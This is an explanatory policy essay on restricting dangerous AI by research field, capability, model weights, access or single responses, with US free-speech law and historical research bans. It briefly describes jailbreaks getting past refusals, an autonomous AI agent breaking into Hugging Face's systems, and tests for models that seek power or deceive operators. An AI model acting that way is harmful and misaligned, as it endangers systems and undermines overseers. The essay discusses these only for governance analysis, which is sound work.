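# What to restrict in dangerous AI: research fields, model capabilities, released weights, access or single responses

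## Five things a rule can restrict, and four tests for choosing

Restrictions on dangerous AI are rules that limit what AI systems can do or what people may do with them. Governments write some of these rules into law, and AI companies write others into their own policies and build them into their products. Most are meant to prevent misuse, such as an AI system helping someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological weapon or commit fraud. But nearly every ability that enables such misuse is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, software that finds holes in a hospital's network can help a criminal or the hospital's own security staff.

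A rule on dangerous AI can restrict a research field, a model's capability, an artifact such as a file of model weights, access to a service, or a single response. The thing a rule forbids or limits is its unit of restriction, and these five units cover most proposals. A research ban and a filter on single responses may both be meant to prevent the same attack, but they bind different people and fail in different ways.

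### From research to a single answer

An AI ability starts as research. Scientists develop a method, test it and publish it, often along with the software and the model itself. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes AI as an unusual science because its practitioners build the objects they study, and other people can then use those objects. A rule at this stage restricts a research field, meaning a whole line of inquiry, regardless of how anyone intends to use the results.

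Training turns the method into a working model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, code and images, then run the model through billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model weights. A second round, post-training, uses narrower data and rewards for good answers to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

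Training gives a model a set of capabilities. A capability is something the model can do if asked in the right way, even if it normally refuses. Developers do not install capabilities one at a time, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers still cannot say which training content leads to which capability. This makes it hard to remove a particular capability by law.

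The finished model is also a file. Like the chips, it is an artifact, a thing that people can copy, ship or withhold. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and people use it through an app or an API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their weights, data and code. The biggest drop in control comes when people download the weights, because their requests no longer have to pass through machines that the provider runs.

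A hosted model has user accounts, so its provider can restrict access by deciding which users may use which functions. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three choices: which parts of the model to share, what people may do with them (read its answers, inspect its internals, train it further) and which groups get that permission.

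The last thing a rule can restrict is the response, a single answer to a single request. A model can be trained to refuse a request, or a safety classifier, which is a separate, smaller AI system, can check requests or answers and block those it flags as dangerous. Some providers add a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does this with flagged requests and tells the user.

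### One ability under five rules

One example is the ability to find and exploit software flaws. A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, and exploiting it means writing code that does that thing. AI systems were already good at finding flaws before the current generation of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the flaws in real software.

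| Unit | What the rule forbids | Who has to obey | What a violation looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research field | Research on AI that attacks software | Universities, companies, funders, publishers | A team builds an experimental hacking agent, or publishes the method |
| Capability | Models that can write working exploits above a set level of difficulty | Developers, including anyone who retrains a model | A tester gets a working exploit out of the model, even if it refused at first |
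| Artifact | Passing the weights of such a model, or the chips to train one, to unapproved recipients | Whoever holds the weights or sells the chips | Someone posts the file online or ships the chips through a third country |
| Access | Opening the exploit-writing functions to people outside a vetted group | The provider and its account holders | An outsider works through a vetted customer's login |
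| Response | Giving an exploit to someone who asks for one | The provider that runs the model | The model prints the exploit |

A field-wide rule restricts the most work, including that of defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) roughly states the case against such a rule in its title. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) list milder options than a ban, including researchers choosing not to publish, conferences reviewing papers for possible harm and, in extreme cases, governments imposing secrecy orders on patents. They still expect limits on ideas to be blunt.

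Restricting a capability is different from restricting a response, though people often confuse the two. A model that declines to write an exploit can still be capable of writing one, and a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, may bring it out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates suppressing a capability, so that the model is unable to help, from teaching the model to refuse. Only the first satisfies a capability rule. In software, however, dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives strong coding skill as its example of a highly valuable capability that attackers could also use, and it is hard to imagine a model that repairs security flaws well but cannot find them. Keeping knowledge out of a model is also a limited safeguard, since a user or a search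 tool can supply the missing information at the moment of use.

Artifact rules restrict who may hold a model, regardless of what the holder types into it. Access rules leave the model file where it is and restrict who can use the model, or which of its functions they can use. For example, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced a service in which the company's strongest model for security work scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer has no way to ask that model for an attack. Anthropic reasons that the risk is highest where a user can steer the model directly.

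In principle, response rules make the finest distinctions. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, smaller versions first, but offered the next one, GPT-3, only through an API. Shevlane observed that this changed the question from whether to release a model to whether to permit a particular application. Answering that question requires more knowledge, and the provider sees the text of a request but not the person or purpose behind it. When one GPT-3 customer, a text adventure game, added a filter against sexual stories about children, players complained that it flagged mentions of an "8-year-old laptop". A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive. The problem is worse with software flaws, because an attacker and a security tester may send exactly the same words.

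### The four tests

The first test is whether anyone can enforce the rule. One could measure this by the share of attempted violations that succeed, and by how much time and money each attempt takes. Enforceability varies among the five partly because some activities are easier to see. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, says that restraining training is much easier than restraining the use of an existing model. That seems right for the largest models, because training them takes many chips for a long time.

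A rule should also preserve benefits, and the natural measure is how much legitimate use it destroys for each unit of harm it prevents. Anderljung and Hazell supply the arithmetic. They multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

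If the product is above one, the harm the rule prevents outweighs the value it destroys. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask a model about a software flaw and one of them is an attacker. A filter blocks attackers 90% of the time and honest users 5% of the time, and a blocked request is a total loss to whoever made it. The Targetedness Ratio is 18, but the filter still blocks about 56 honest people for every attacker. It is therefore worthwhile only if an average attack does at least 56 times as much harm as an average honest request does good. A serious intrusion may easily do that much harm, but petty mischief doesn't.

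The third test is reversibility, which one could measure by the time and cost of undoing a mistake. A rule that is too strict delays useful work, which can resume once the rule is lifted, though the lost time can't be recovered. A rule that is too loose may allow a release that can't be undone. A provider can withdraw a function from a hosted model the same day, but nobody can recall published weights. Download sites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private disks. Even a holder who wants to give a model up has difficulty proving it because, as *The Closing Window* points out, nobody has solved the problem of verifying that weights have been deleted.

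Finally, the rule has to be lawful, which means that a statute gives the rule-maker this power and that the rule would survive a challenge in court. Whether it passes this test can depend on what it restricts. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. A central legal question was whether using a model on someone else's server counts as an export (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

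### Substitution

A rule on any of the five units can pass every test above and still achieve little because of substitution, which means getting the restricted help from another source that the rule does not cover.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. An attacker could have made the same switch, though Hugging Face does not know what model this one used.

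People may be able to get around a restriction on any of the five units. If one country closes a research field, laboratories elsewhere can continue the work. If one developer removes a capability from its model, users can switch to another model. Someone denied a model's weights can download a rival's or try distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and can copy much of an ability without the original file. Someone denied access to one provider's service can try another provider, and someone whose request is blocked can send it to a model with no filter.

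Substitution weakens a rule more when the substitute is better and arrives sooner. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general ability in early 2026. A report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

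David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, came close to concluding that restricting anything with a free equivalent is pointless. After the Hugging Face case, he wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face itself, however, said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Sacks's point has real force, but a delay of a few months can be worth having if defenders use it to repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. That was Anthropic's stated reason for first giving its strongest models to a small group of organisations. The argument that "they could get it anyway" can also be repeated for each new release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term marginal risk for the extra danger a release adds to what is already available, and warns that a series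 of small additions can make a large total.

Substitution also changes the calculation in the filter example. If half of the attackers whom the filter stops get equal help elsewhere, the filter prevents half as much harm per caught misuse on average, and an attack has to do 111 times as much harm as an honest request does good for the filter to be worthwhile. Honest users can switch too, as Hugging Face did, so blocking them does less harm. We need evidence to tell which group switches more easily, and it may be the attackers.

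### Why the units are hard to compare

Ideally, someone would impose each of the five rules in turn on the same ability and count the attacks and lost work under each, but nobody has done this. Kembery and colleagues complained in 2024 that, even for access alone, much of the basic work rested on theoretical risks and benefits, with little data.

Instead, each unit has its own kind of evidence. For research fields, it is mostly accounts of moratoriums and bans in other sciences. For capabilities, it comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers remove knowledge from a model, or keep it out of the training data, and then try to put it back. Evidence on artifact rules comes from licences, sales figures and smuggling cases. For access, there are companies' operating records and interviews with the people who run the systems; Shevlane conducted 42 with members of the AI research community.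 Researchers study responses by attacking safeguards and counting both the harmful requests that get through and the harmless ones that are refused.

These methods have different limits. A historical ban happened only once, so it has no control group. A laboratory experiment can measure how much retraining it takes to restore an ability, but not whether a real attacker would bother when another model is free. Company records leave out misuse that nobody noticed. There is also no obvious way to compare a score on a hacking test, a year's delay in a research programme and a shipment of chips that customs officers stopped.

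## The argument for each unit, and where it stands in US law

No trial has compared the five kinds of rule side by side, so people who prefer one mostly rely on arguments. Those arguments overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that some AI abilities could be dangerous and that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree about how bad the worst misuse would be and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool.

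In the United States, a rule must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech. Research papers count as speech, and program code sometimes does. The courts haven't settled whether model weights or chatbot answers do.

### Speech, code and the Bernstein case

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so a company can block a customer's question, but a law ordering it to do so may be unconstitutional. How much the government has to prove depends on the kind of law. A prior restraint, which stops speech before it is published, is the hardest to defend. The government lost when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and lawyers read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

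A content-based law, which restricts speech on particular subjects, has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling interest, and the law must restrict little more speech than that interest requires. A content-neutral law regulates when, where or how people speak, or affects speech only as a side effect. It has to pass an easier test, called intermediate scrutiny.

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examines which constitutional test each part of AI development would face. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, supervised the work. MIRI calls it a starting point. Some of the paper's conclusions are awkward for MIRI's own proposals, which makes those conclusions slightly more credible.

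Most legal arguments about AI models go back to the *Bernstein* case. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The US restricted exports of encryption, and the State Department refused to let him share either the program or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued. The trial court ruled that the paper was speech, as were the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, and its object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed about source code, because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, but explicitly left object code undecided. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government settled before they could rule.

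Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely. The slogan that Silicon Valley took from it, "code is speech", is also too broad, because a judge still has to ask whether a law targets the ideas that code expresses or what the code does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted the unlocking.

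### Research fields

The case for stopping a line of research comes mainly from MIRI. Peter Barnett, a researcher there, argues in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. He therefore wants governments to be able to cap the computing power used in any training run, and to gather large groups of chips in data centres where inspectors can watch them.

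But research keeps weakening the cap. Every year, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, and the estimates Barnett cites range from 3 times less to 60 times less. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can't find clusters smaller than 1,000. Someone could train that model in hiding after a little over four years at the slow rate, or less than 14 months at the fast rate. A cap therefore lasts only if governments also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI and into ways of training one model across many scattered clusters.

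A government that waits until the danger is obvious can't take back methods that have already been published. Barnett rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and warns that people may learn only afterwards that they have "passed a threshold that we couldn't see in advance".

The main objection is that nobody could enforce such a rule, and Barnett's own paper contains much of the evidence for it. Researchers carry their methods in their heads and can move to a country that refuses inspections. Barnett suggests tracking them and interviewing them regularly about their work, which would be an extraordinary level of surveillance for a profession. States that won't open their military data centres to inspectors are unlikely to open their classified research programmes either. Barnett replies that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might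 notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. That's plausible while humans do the research, but Barnett concedes that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective if AI systems can do it, and the leading companies are racing to build such systems.

If some thresholds are invisible and crossing them can't be undone, that is a good reason to keep the option of a ban but a weaker reason to impose one, because the same reasoning would have justified a ban five years ago and will justify one at any later date. Barnett seems to recognise this. For now, Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring, following what AI systems can do and talking to China, all of which are much less burdensome than closing down a field.

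A research ban is probably the hardest of the five rules to defend in law. Mark says it would be a classic prior restraint for the government to classify AI research as secret. Papers are speech, and by *Bernstein*'s reasoning the code that trains a model probably is too, since engineers write it, read it and discuss it with one another. A company's private algorithm may get less protection than one an academic wants to teach. The government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard, and Mark finds no clear precedent for a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. The nearest precedent is a 1979 order against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled.

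Mark wrote in 2025 that AI's destructive power had not yet been demonstrated as the bomb's had. Real AI-run intrusions have occurred since then, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but none has come close to causing irreparable damage to the nation. Chips, however, fall outside the First Amendment, so Barnett's limits on hardware would be fairly safe from a free-speech challenge. The limits on research that keep those hardware limits from eroding would not be.

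### Capabilities

A more appealing idea is to allow the research and the models and remove only the dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relied on this distinction in a July 2026 post that called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants every sufficiently capable model to go through mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend). He also mentions joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

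A capability rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on things that don't matter much for safety. It can apply equally to Chinese and American models, and to open and closed ones. Weak models, which include most of what startups and universities produce, would need no tests.

However, a dangerous capability is sometimes also useful, as with finding software flaws. The overlap is smaller in biology, where few people have a legitimate need for a model that can help turn a virus into a weapon. Removing that skill would hurt legitimate users much less than removing the ability to read code critically, so supporters of capability rules can reasonably argue for starting with biology. Experiments are needed to determine whether anyone can remove the skill without making the model worse at ordinary biology.

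A capability rule also needs a test that people can trust. Amodei says the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", but someone still has to decide in advance which test score is too high. Barnett, who wants much stricter rules than Amodei, doubts that current tests are adequate for this, since they often miss important abilities and their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. The tests would also have to be global, as Amodei admits, because a model that fails in California could still be released in Shanghai. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them.

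The legal position depends on how the government writes the rule. Courts have often upheld rules about what software does. Mark's examples are a registration requirement for sellers of software that gives trading advice and restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns. By the same reasoning, a test of whether a model seeks power or deceives its operators may count as content-neutral. A test of whether a model will give the recipe for a pathogen depends on the content of the text, so it would probably face strict scrutiny.

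Mark thinks the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack. A court that accepted such an indirect danger as grounds for a restriction might also accept the danger from a model that helps with bioweapons. The analogy is imperfect because the law in *Holder* covered help to particular groups, while a rule on models affects what everyone can read.

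A law about how to train a model would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a law about what the model can do. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that choosing training data, setting a model's objectives and shaping its guardrails are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of articles. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a recent Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a similar problem for any law that regulates what companies write in the documents that set out their models' values.

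Side effects would make a training mandate even harder to defend. Mark cites an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. If removing one ability can change what a model says about unrelated subjects, a challenger can argue that the law censors far more than it needs to.

### Weights

The dispute over weights escalated in July 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the trigger was the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered taking action. On 24 July, Microsoft's website published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations, eventually including Nvidia,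 Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei explained why in a post.

The argument for controlling weights is that a mistaken release is permanent. Amodei writes that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", and the signatories agree in almost the same words. They call the risks "real and distinct" and acknowledge that modified versions are difficult to trace.

The signatories dispute that permanence is a reason to hold back. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run and adapt themselves. Closed models aren't inherently safe either, they say, because people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, which became secure partly because many people could look for flaws. Their economic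 argument is that a hospital or a small firm can build on an open model without paying frontier prices for every task or being locked in to one supplier.

Amodei agrees with most of the economics but disputes the claim about defence, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. This applies especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence takes years even in the best case, as Covid vaccines showed. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Once And Future Fable #5* similarly argues that defenders against hacking need the better model first, because attackers with an equal one can do a lot of damage before anyone finishes patching.

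Amodei and Mowshowitz seem to have the stronger argument here. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source program, they fix it and everyone installs the update, but if an open-weight model turns out to give good advice on pathogens, the copies people have already downloaded will keep giving it. The signatories are right, though, that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off or filter, as Hugging Face did in July. The best rule may differ between hacking and biology, in which case a single rule for all weights is a poor idea.

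Companies on both sides of this argument have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models from competition. That accusation doesn't fit Amodei's opposition to a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. He opposes the ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and says openly that it would shield American AI companies from competition. But he does support fewer chips for China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and the mandatory tests. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds in its headline that the company just wants to "ban everything that makes them good". That is an unfair description of the tests, which apply to closed models too. It is a stronger criticism of the limits on chips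 and distillation, which Amodei supports partly because they would keep Chinese models weaker.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, makes a political rather than commercial case for open weights, presenting them as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. Amodei also worries about authoritarian rule, but his concern is a powerful model that a government trains in secret for its army and police. A rule about publishing weights wouldn't apply to that model.

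Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech in most cases. They are billions of numbers that control what a machine does, and even an expert can't read them the way a programmer reads source code. Someone could learn from studying them, but Rozenshtein borrows a reply from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that you can also learn how a padlock works by taking one apart, and nobody thinks that makes padlocks speech. Mark reaches the same conclusion by comparing weights to object code, but overstates the support for it by writing that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. The court had declined to decide whether object code was protected.

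Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government can't ban the sale of a video game merely because the game is made of object code. In 2024 he could answer that most people used hosted models and didn't need the weights. That answer is weaker now that many American businesses run open models themselves.

One article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which would put any restriction on them under strict scrutiny. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) is more cautious. It argues that although it's unclear whether weights are speech, any government licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. That seems sensible, since the safeguards would be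 a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole system after a dangerous model is already out.

A rule on weights also needs a statute to authorise it, and this may be the bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. Mark concludes that no existing agency can restrict the publication of weights in general. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act for its AI order, but that act exists to secure supplies for national defence, and using it to keep something off the market would be odd. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise finds that the Court's rulings have left the federal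 government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight AI.

### Access

Shevlane calls the alternative structured access. People use a hosted model without getting the file, on conditions that the developer can change. In principle, this keeps mistakes reversible and preserves nearly all of the benefit, since most people only want to use the model. The developer can also provide the head start that Mowshowitz wants by giving the people who run power grids access before everyone else.

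The US government has adopted a mild version. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an executive order of 2 June that sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and can work with it to give trusted partners early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Thirty days is a short time to repair a country's software, but AISI found that open models trail closed ones on hacking tasks, so defenders with early access would have some additional months before attackers got an equivalent open model.

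Critics of structured access usually object that it concentrates a great deal of power in a few hands. The signatories of the industry letter warn that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure. Providers must also decide who counts as a defender, and a well-known bank will qualify more easily than an unknown security researcher in Nairobi. Governments can then pressure the provider. After the export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to block them for everyone, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in June 2026 that one official's decision had in effect shut down whole models.

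Supporters of structured access don't have a full answer to this worry about power. An access rule is enforceable because a few companies control who can use the models, and that concentration of control also makes abuse possible.

The First Amendment doesn't apply when a company chooses its own customers. If the government requires a licence before a company may open a model to the public, Mark expects courts to treat the requirement as an administrative prior restraint. Such a system can be lawful, but it needs clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify any refusal. The system wouldn't need these safeguards if a court considered it content-neutral.

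The June order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. By October, however, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing a de facto licensing system for AI models, under a framework that the administration had not published. It was unclear even which models the framework covered. If a court treated this system as licensing of speech, a secret framework would fail the requirement of clear standards. But it would be difficult to get the issue to court, because a company that cooperates "voluntarily" for fear of something worse has little reason to sue.

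The First Amendment may allow more restrictions on weights than on access. If Rozenshtein is right, a weights file isn't speech, but using a model may be protected, and access rules limit use directly.

### Responses and uses

Many American lawmakers favor the approach that AI Central's *Free to Build* sums up as "regulate how AI is used, and leave how AI is built to the builders". Supporters of this approach can point out that the harm happens when someone uses a model and that existing law already covers much of it. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not a chatbot helped, and the June executive order directs the Justice Department to pursue people who use AI to do it. Colorado has also moved toward this approach. In May its governor signed a replacement for a 2024 law that had put duties on developers as well as on businesses using AI. The new law concentrates on use, with requirements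 such as disclosure and human review of important decisions.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June 2026. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, Section 121 of the draft would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still make rules on deploying, distributing, offering or using models.

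AI Central's slogan doesn't quite fit the draft, because federal rules would still apply to building AI. According to Akin Gump, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their risk management plans, disclose what their models can do, report safety incidents and submit to independent checks. The draft would largely leave the regulation of building AI to the federal government and the regulation of its use to the states.

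The advocacy group Public Citizen condemned the draft for taking away states' power to protect consumers, workers and children. According to AI Central, rules on use cover things like hiring and lending, while the serious safety duties concern how companies train, evaluate and release models. Rules on use also mostly work by punishing people afterwards. This is fine for fraud but much less useful against someone who wants to start a pandemic, who may not care about prison and whose victims can't get compensation.

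The line is also hard to draw, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes. Suppose a state law requires tests before a company posts weights online. AI Central counts release as part of development, though posting a file sounds more like distribution, which would leave the law standing. Blocked responses raise the same problem. A law requiring an AI system to withhold an exploit regulates development if the model refuses because of its training, but arguably regulates deployment if a separate safety classifier blocks the exploit, even though the user sees no difference.

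Speech law is simple to apply to uses of AI but difficult to apply to its responses. Nobody has a First Amendment right to break into a hospital's network. But Mark expects courts to protect a chatbot's answers as the amplified speech of the person using it, without giving the model any rights of its own. Barthold reaches a similar conclusion because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. On either view, a law that orders companies to block answers on a certain subject is content-based. A narrow law about building biological weapons might survive strict scrutiny, but a law against answering questions about hacking probably wouldn't, because it would cover every security course in the country.

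A company's own filter is much easier to defend legally, and if Barthold is right about editorial control, the First Amendment protects it. But the Cato Institute worries about filters that are neither fully voluntary nor mandatory. Under the Great American AI Act, developers would face audits, "voluntary" federal standards and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a company might block a lot of lawful speech to avoid those penalties. Cato suggests requiring the standards to be content-neutral and to limit any suppression to a short list of catastrophic harms.

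### A comparison with invented numbers

A formula makes some of these disagreements easier to see. Let H be the harm misuse would do without a rule, and B the benefit of legitimate use over the same period, in the same units.

Net value = H × share of harmful use covered × (1 − share that evades or substitutes) − B × share of benefit lost

The table compares a ban on a research field with blocking single responses. All of the numbers are invented, and B is 400 throughout.

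| Rule | Harmful use covered | Share that evades or substitutes | Benefit lost | Net value if H = 100 | Net value if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field ban | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −128 | 520 |
| Response blocking | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 34 | 412 |

The ban prevents 72% of the harm but always causes a loss of 200. Response blocking prevents 42% and causes a loss of 8. When H is 100, the ban does more damage than the misuse it prevents. When H is 1,000, it's the better rule, and the ranking changes at H = 640. Much of the actual dispute is between people who could agree on every other number here but favor different rules because some are thinking of stolen passwords and others of a pandemic.

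Suppose half of the dangerous research moves abroad, so that the ban's evasion share is 0.5. H now has to reach 6,400 before the ban is the better rule. If the share rises above about 0.53, the ban prevents less harm than response blocking does, however large H is. One way to read Barnett's warning that governments may act too late is that each published method makes a future ban easier to evade, until it's no longer worth having at any level of danger. Barnett's critics would say we passed this point some time ago. Reasoning alone can't settle the disagreement, because the evasion share depends on what researchers and attackers do when someone tries to stop them. Nor can it settle the share of benefit lost, which advocates on every side tend to assume is small for the rule they like.

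H is harder to estimate, because most of it comes from a harm that hasn't happened. Suppose H is either 5,000 or 100. If the chance of 5,000 is 10%, the average is 590 and response blocking is better. If the chance is 12%, the average is 688 and the field ban is better. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to tell 10% from 12%.

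## Historical cases of restricting a field of research

How well a research ban works depends largely on how scientists respond to it, and four cases from biology and physics give some idea of how they do. Biologists limited their own work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on mirror bacteria in 2024. The US government restricted nuclear physics through criminal law and risky virus research by withholding grants.

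### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they call recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg shelved the plan. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", asking researchers everywhere to hold off on such experiments.

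In the 1974 Berg letter, biologists asked for a halt to only two kinds of experiment, though people often remember it as a moratorium on genetic engineering. The first kind gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. For experiments with other animal DNA, the biologists asked only that scientists think carefully beforehand.

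Nobody could enforce the moratorium. Berg later wrote that scientists observed it universally, which is plausible, since few laboratories had mastered the technique and their members knew one another. But nobody counted how many experiments it prevented.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Their summary statement sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with safeguards, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. It kept a ban on a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into binding guidelines for its grantees. It enforced them in 1981 by taking grants away from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles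 doctor who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval. Private companies could ignore the guidelines, though many promised to follow them.

The rules did hinder useful work, most of all cancer research, because tumour viruses were under some of the tightest restrictions. In 1977 a San Francisco team copying the rat insulin gene, a step towards making insulin in bacteria, found that it had used a carrier molecule the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed its samples and started again.

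The NIH then tested the fear directly. Its scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria inside a maximum-security laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice hardly ever became infected. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from its rules. Asilomar's defenders rightly count this as a success, but it depended on scientists being able to test the worst case safely on mice.

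The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. A letter in *Science* asking scientists to pause some experiments could not have stopped the Soviet Union, which in the same decade was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering. The programme breached a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972.

### Atomic secrets

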